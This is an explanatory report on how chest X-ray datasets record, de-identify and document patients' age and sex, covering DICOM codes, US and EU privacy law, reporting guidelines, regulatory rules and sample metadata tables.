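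HL7 warns that the code "masked" can itself breach confidentiality. If a hospital hides the sex of only three patients out of 10,000, the code draws attention to those three. The code reveals nothing about any one patient when the hospital hides sex for everyone.

The code lists in DICOM (2026) have separate codes for unknown, undetermined, ambiguous and other sex. The ordinary Patient's Sex field can't record these distinctions, so the column that gives the reason for a missing value also has to keep "unknown" separate from "other".

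### What de-identification removes by default

Under the default de-identification profile in DICOM (2026), software removes the patient's age and either blanks the birth date and sex or replaces them with dummy values. Software that claims to follow the profile must come with a document that lists the fields it fills with dummy values and explains how it generates those values. Users who suspect that a dataset contains dummy values can ask its publisher for that document.

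To keep age and sex when de-identifying images, the hospital has to switch on the Retain Patient Characteristics Option. The team behind MIMIC-CXR did not use it. DICOM (2026) requires software with this option to keep age, sex, height and weight in the header. The option also covers ethnic group, smoking status, pregnancy status and Sex Parameters for Clinical Use, but not birth date or gender identity.

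De-identified files should list the methods used on them. In the list of codes in IHE's *De-Identification Handbook*, a guide from an organisation that promotes the joint use of health-data standards, 113100 is the default profile and 113108 is the option for keeping patient characteristics. These codes can help explain a gap:

- If a file has the code 113108 but no age, the hospital probably never filled in the field.
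- If the file has only 113100, the software probably removed the age, and the hospital may still have it.

The codes don't reliably show which fields were kept, because some publishers apply only part of an option. RSNA's protocol for its COVID-19 images, for example, kept age and sex but not every field that the option covers.

TCIA (2015), which describes how The Cancer Imaging Archive prepares its images, lists age and sex among the fields that the archive's script keeps. Yet fewer than half of the archive's human studies reported either one in 2023. Some hospitals may have left out the optional age field, or removed it before sending their files.

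The newer sex field can become misleading after de-identification. The default profile deletes the start and end dates of each entry unless the hospital chooses an option that keeps or shifts dates. Under DICOM's rules, an entry with neither date applies to the patient's whole life. The man in the example would then have two contradictory entries, both apparently valid at all times. A publisher can prevent this by keeping only the entry that applied on the day of the X-ray.

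### Weighing privacy against use

Age and sex rarely identify anyone by themselves. According to the DICOM standard, they narrow down who the patient could be, but only for someone with other information to match them against. Suppose a collection includes only one 88-year-old man X-rayed at a small hospital in March 2021. A neighbour who knew about the visit could find his image and read the diagnosis. If the collection left out the hospital and the date, or included 40 such men, the neighbour could not pick him out.

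Removing age from a dataset also protects patients less than it might seem, because a model can often estimate age from the image. However, these estimates are too rough for a reliable audit.

#### US law

In the US, section 164.514 of the federal health privacy regulations, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, allows two ways to de-identify data. An expert can determine that the risk of identifying someone is very small, or the hospital can remove every identifier on a fixed list. The list includes ages over 89 and birth years that would reveal them, but the hospital may group these patients into a single category of 90 or over.

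The rule allows ages up to 89 to stay in the data. After researchers raised concerns, the US health department clarified that infants' ages can also be given in months or days, according to *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the law firm Bricker's account of the rule. A US hospital that deletes every patient's age therefore removes more than the fixed list requires.

Publishers record the ages of the oldest patients in different ways. The Cancer Imaging Archive writes "90+", which doesn't fit DICOM's format of three digits and a letter, while MIMIC-IV uses 91. "090Y" fits the format but looks like an exact age, so the documentation has to explain that it means 90 or older.

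Researchers who need more detail can ask for a limited data set, which NIH (2019) describes as health information that excludes 16 categories of direct identifiers, such as names, but can include dates, cities and postcodes. The recipient has to sign an agreement on how they will use and protect the data. Bricker notes that the department's proposed version could also include exact ages of 90 or over. That would suit a study of the very old, for whom "90 or over" is too broad.

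#### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no cut-off age. It exempts data as anonymous only if nobody could identify the patient by any means reasonably likely to be used. If a hospital keeps a key that links the images to names, the data remain personal data at least for the hospital. Health data have extra protection, and researchers need a specific legal ground to process them.

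The regulation also limits personal data to what is necessary for the stated purpose. Ages are necessary if that purpose includes checking whether a diagnostic model works at every age, although publishers sometimes treat the limit as a reason to delete age and sex. The publisher should write down that purpose before collecting the data.

#### Age bands

Age bands protect patients by putting more people in each group, but they can fail if the publisher leaves related details in place. In an example from IHE's handbook, software replaces a 38-year-old man's age with a band of 35 to 39 and shortens his birth date to "1985". Anyone who knew the scan was from 2023 could work out that he was 37 or 38, so the band would add no protection. The banded value, "035Y-039Y", also isn't valid in the DICOM format, so bands are better stored in a separate column.

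Wide bands can hide serious errors. Suppose a developer tests a cardiomegaly model on 400 healthy children, and the collection gives their ages only as "0 to 17". The exact ages would have shown this:

| Age | Healthy children | False alarms | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 to 6 | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| 7 to 17 | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| All, 0 to 17 | 400 | 44 | 11% |

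The developer sees only the last row and reports a false positive rate of 11%. A hospital with a large maternity unit then tries the model on 400 healthy children, of whom 200 are under 1, 100 are aged 1 to 6 and 100 are aged 7 to 17. It gets 120 false alarms, a rate of 30%. Within each age group, the model performs the same in both places, but nobody could predict the hospital's result from the single rate for the whole band.

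If a publisher has to use age bands, they should be narrow at ages when the body changes quickly, with breaks at least at 1, 2, 7 and 18 years. A band of 15 to 24, for example, would mix children with adults. The publisher can also count the patients in each combination of age, sex and hospital, and merge only the groups that are too small.

#### Open or controlled access

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues point out that even anonymised data can carry a risk of re-identification, so no way of publishing ages is completely safe. Controlled access reduces the risk by limiting who receives the data and what they may do with them. MIMIC-IV is shared this way, and many of the comparisons by age and sex described earlier depended on it. But fewer people can check the data, and students or researchers without an institution may not qualify for access.

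A publisher can release both an open version and a restricted one. The open version could give the age in whole years up to 89, the age in months for small children, and the sex, but leave out the hospital and real dates. Researchers who sign an agreement could also receive the hospital, the scanner and the shifted dates. This is a better starting point than removing age and sex from the open version, because nearly every user needs them and far fewer need to know which hospital took the image.

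When a dataset covers a rare disease or comes from a small hospital, even age and sex may be enough to identify a patient. Controlled access is then better than a public version with age bands too wide to be of much use.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published its recommendations in December 2024. Of the four guidelines discussed here, only these are written mainly for people who publish or choose datasets. The other three are checklists for research papers. CLAIM, last updated in 2024, covers AI in medical imaging. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, and STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of how accurately AI diagnoses a condition.

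| Guideline | Age and sex | Missing values |
|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together | Describe who is in the dataset, who is absent and how the categories were defined; test performance in groups at risk of harm | Report what is missing and the likely reasons |
| CLAIM | Give patients' demographic characteristics separately for the training, validation and test data | Explain how the study handled them |
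| TRIPOD+AI | Describe patients from each data source; report performance in key subgroups with confidence intervals | Report the amount, how the study handled them, and what users should do if an input is unavailable |
| STARD-AI | Describe the participants; address possible bias and fairness | Explain how the study handled missing test results and missing reference diagnoses |

A study may need more than one checklist. CLAIM and STARD-AI best fit software that detects a pneumothorax. If a model combines the image with the patient's age to estimate disease risk, TRIPOD+AI also applies, and its item on unavailable inputs matters because some patients' ages will be unknown.

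A paper can satisfy a checklist item on missing data with the sentence "we excluded incomplete records". Readers would still not know how many records were excluded, or whether most of them belonged to healthy people. A table of missing values by diagnosis would show both in only a few more lines.

### US and EU rules in December 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published guidance on analysing medical device studies by sex (2014) and by age, race and ethnicity (2017). Its most detailed advice on AI is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft issued in January 2025. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe the patients in their training and test data, show that these patients resemble those the device is intended for, and report performance in subgroups such as those defined by age and sex. It also includes an example model card, a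 short summary of a model's purpose, data and performance.

FDA guidance is not binding, whether draft or final. A manufacturer can use another approach that satisfies the law, and the agency can authorise a device whose public summary gives no results by age or sex.

The EU AI Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk if an independent body must assess them before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic software. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data for these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for their purpose. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and identify gaps that prevent compliance with the Act.

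Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not list age and sex as compulsory fields, but a developer would find it hard to show that a set of chest X-rays represents a hospital's patients without knowing the ages of the people X-rayed. The Act also requires developers to consider whether a high-risk system could harm people under 18 and, where appropriate, to state its performance for specific groups in the instructions.

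The same article allows developers to process specially protected data, such as ethnicity or health data, if they strictly need it to detect and correct bias and if they meet several safeguards. Age and sex are not specially protected categories on their own, but they become part of a health record when stored with a diagnosis.

As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The original Act set their start date as 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year. The EU's separate rules for medical devices and data protection already apply.

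### What studies and manufacturers report

Published evidence falls far short of these recommendations. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026) describes Shannon Walston and colleagues' review of 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 studies (14%), covering 52 products (21%), gave demographic details and results for subgroups. Such reporting had not become more common over time.

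Even studies that record sex may have too few patients to compare men with women. Walston and colleagues looked at datasets from studies of tuberculosis detection software and judged 67% of those with usable figures to be at risk of this problem.

Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reported on an analysis by George Siontis and colleagues of 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. About three-quarters were for radiology. Clinical performance studies were available for 505 of the 903 at authorisation.

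| | Devices | Share of the 505 with a study | Share of all 903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on sex subgroups | 145 | 28.7% | 16.1% |
| Information on age subgroups | 117 | 23.2% | 13.0% |

The two reviews can't be compared directly. Walston and colleagues counted published studies, and one product can have several, while Siontis and colleagues counted devices. Siontis and colleagues also used public documents, so they may have missed results that manufacturers gave only to the FDA. "Information on sex subgroups" is a looser standard than results for each sex, so the share of devices with a usable comparison could be lower than 28.7%. Still, most hospitals considering such a product can't look up how well it works for women or for people over 80.

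Academic research on eye care describes patients somewhat better. Of the 268 studies that Ong and colleagues reviewed, 122 (46%) reported sex and 35 (13%) reported gender. The share that reported sex was 54% in the second half of 2020 and 44% in the first half of 2023, with no clear trend. These studies appeared before most of the current guidelines, so they can't show whether the guidelines have helped.

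### A sample record

The table below shows how a collection's metadata file might record three invented X-rays. The first patient is a baby, the second is 93, and the third has an impossible recorded age and declined to state a sex.

| Field | Image 0412 | Image 0413 | Image 0414 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient number | P187 | P188 | P189 |
| View | AP | PA | PA |
| Age at imaging | 11 | 90 | (empty) |
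| Age unit | months | years | (empty) |
| Age precision | exact | 90 or over | (empty) |
| Age source | birth and imaging dates | birth and imaging dates | (empty) |
| Reason age is missing | (empty) | (empty) | error; original entry was 238 |
| Age estimated from image | (empty) | (empty) | 52 years |
| Sex | M | F | (empty) |
| Sex source | hospital registration | hospital registration | (empty) |
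| Reason sex is missing | (empty) | (empty) | asked-declined |
| DICOM Patient's Age | 011M | 090Y | (absent) |
| DICOM Patient's Sex | M | F | (empty) |
| De-identification codes | 113100, 113107, 113108 | 113100, 113107, 113108 | 113100, 113107, 113108 |

Code 113107 means that the publisher shifted the dates but kept the intervals between them. The third patient has an estimated age but no estimated sex, because guessing sex from the image would override the patient's decision not to state it.

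### A sample dataset statement

The metadata file describes individual images. Users also need a summary of the whole collection, such as this one for an invented set of chest X-rays labelled for pleural effusion.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Contents | 10,000 X-rays of 6,200 patients from hospitals A and B, 2021 to 2024; version 1.2 |
| Meaning of age | Age on the day of the X-ray, in months under age 2 and in whole years from then on; 90 stands for 90 or over |
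| Images by age | Under 1: 40; 1–17: 160; 18–39: 1,700; 40–59: 2,900; 60–79: 3,200; 80–89: 900; 90 or over: 200 |
| Missing ages | 900 images (9%): 700 because hospital B's old software did not export the age, 188 for unknown reasons, 12 because the recorded age was impossible |
| Missing ages by label | 45 of 1,500 images with an effusion (3%); 855 of 8,500 without one (10%) |
| Meaning of sex | Sex as recorded at hospital registration; neither hospital collected gender identity |
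| Images by sex | Male: 4,950; female: 4,750; other: 10; missing: 290 (not asked: 250; declined: 40) |
| De-identification | DICOM default profile, with options to keep patient characteristics and shift dates; no dummy values for age or sex |
| Access | Images, labels, age and sex are public; hospital, scanner and shifted dates require a signed agreement |
| Known limits | Most missing ages come from hospital B; 40 images are too few to test a model on infants |
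| Corrections | Users can report errors to the named contact; each new version lists what changed |

A reader can calculate from the row on missing ages by label that dropping every image without an age would raise the share of images with an effusion from 15% to 16%. The change is small, but the reader would also see that most of the dropped images come from one hospital, and could check whether a model performs differently there.

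The publisher should put the statement in the same download as the images. The CheXpert team released the dataset without a datasheet, and some of its members later helped write one. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that the dataset's page did not link to the datasheet, so many users may never have seen it.
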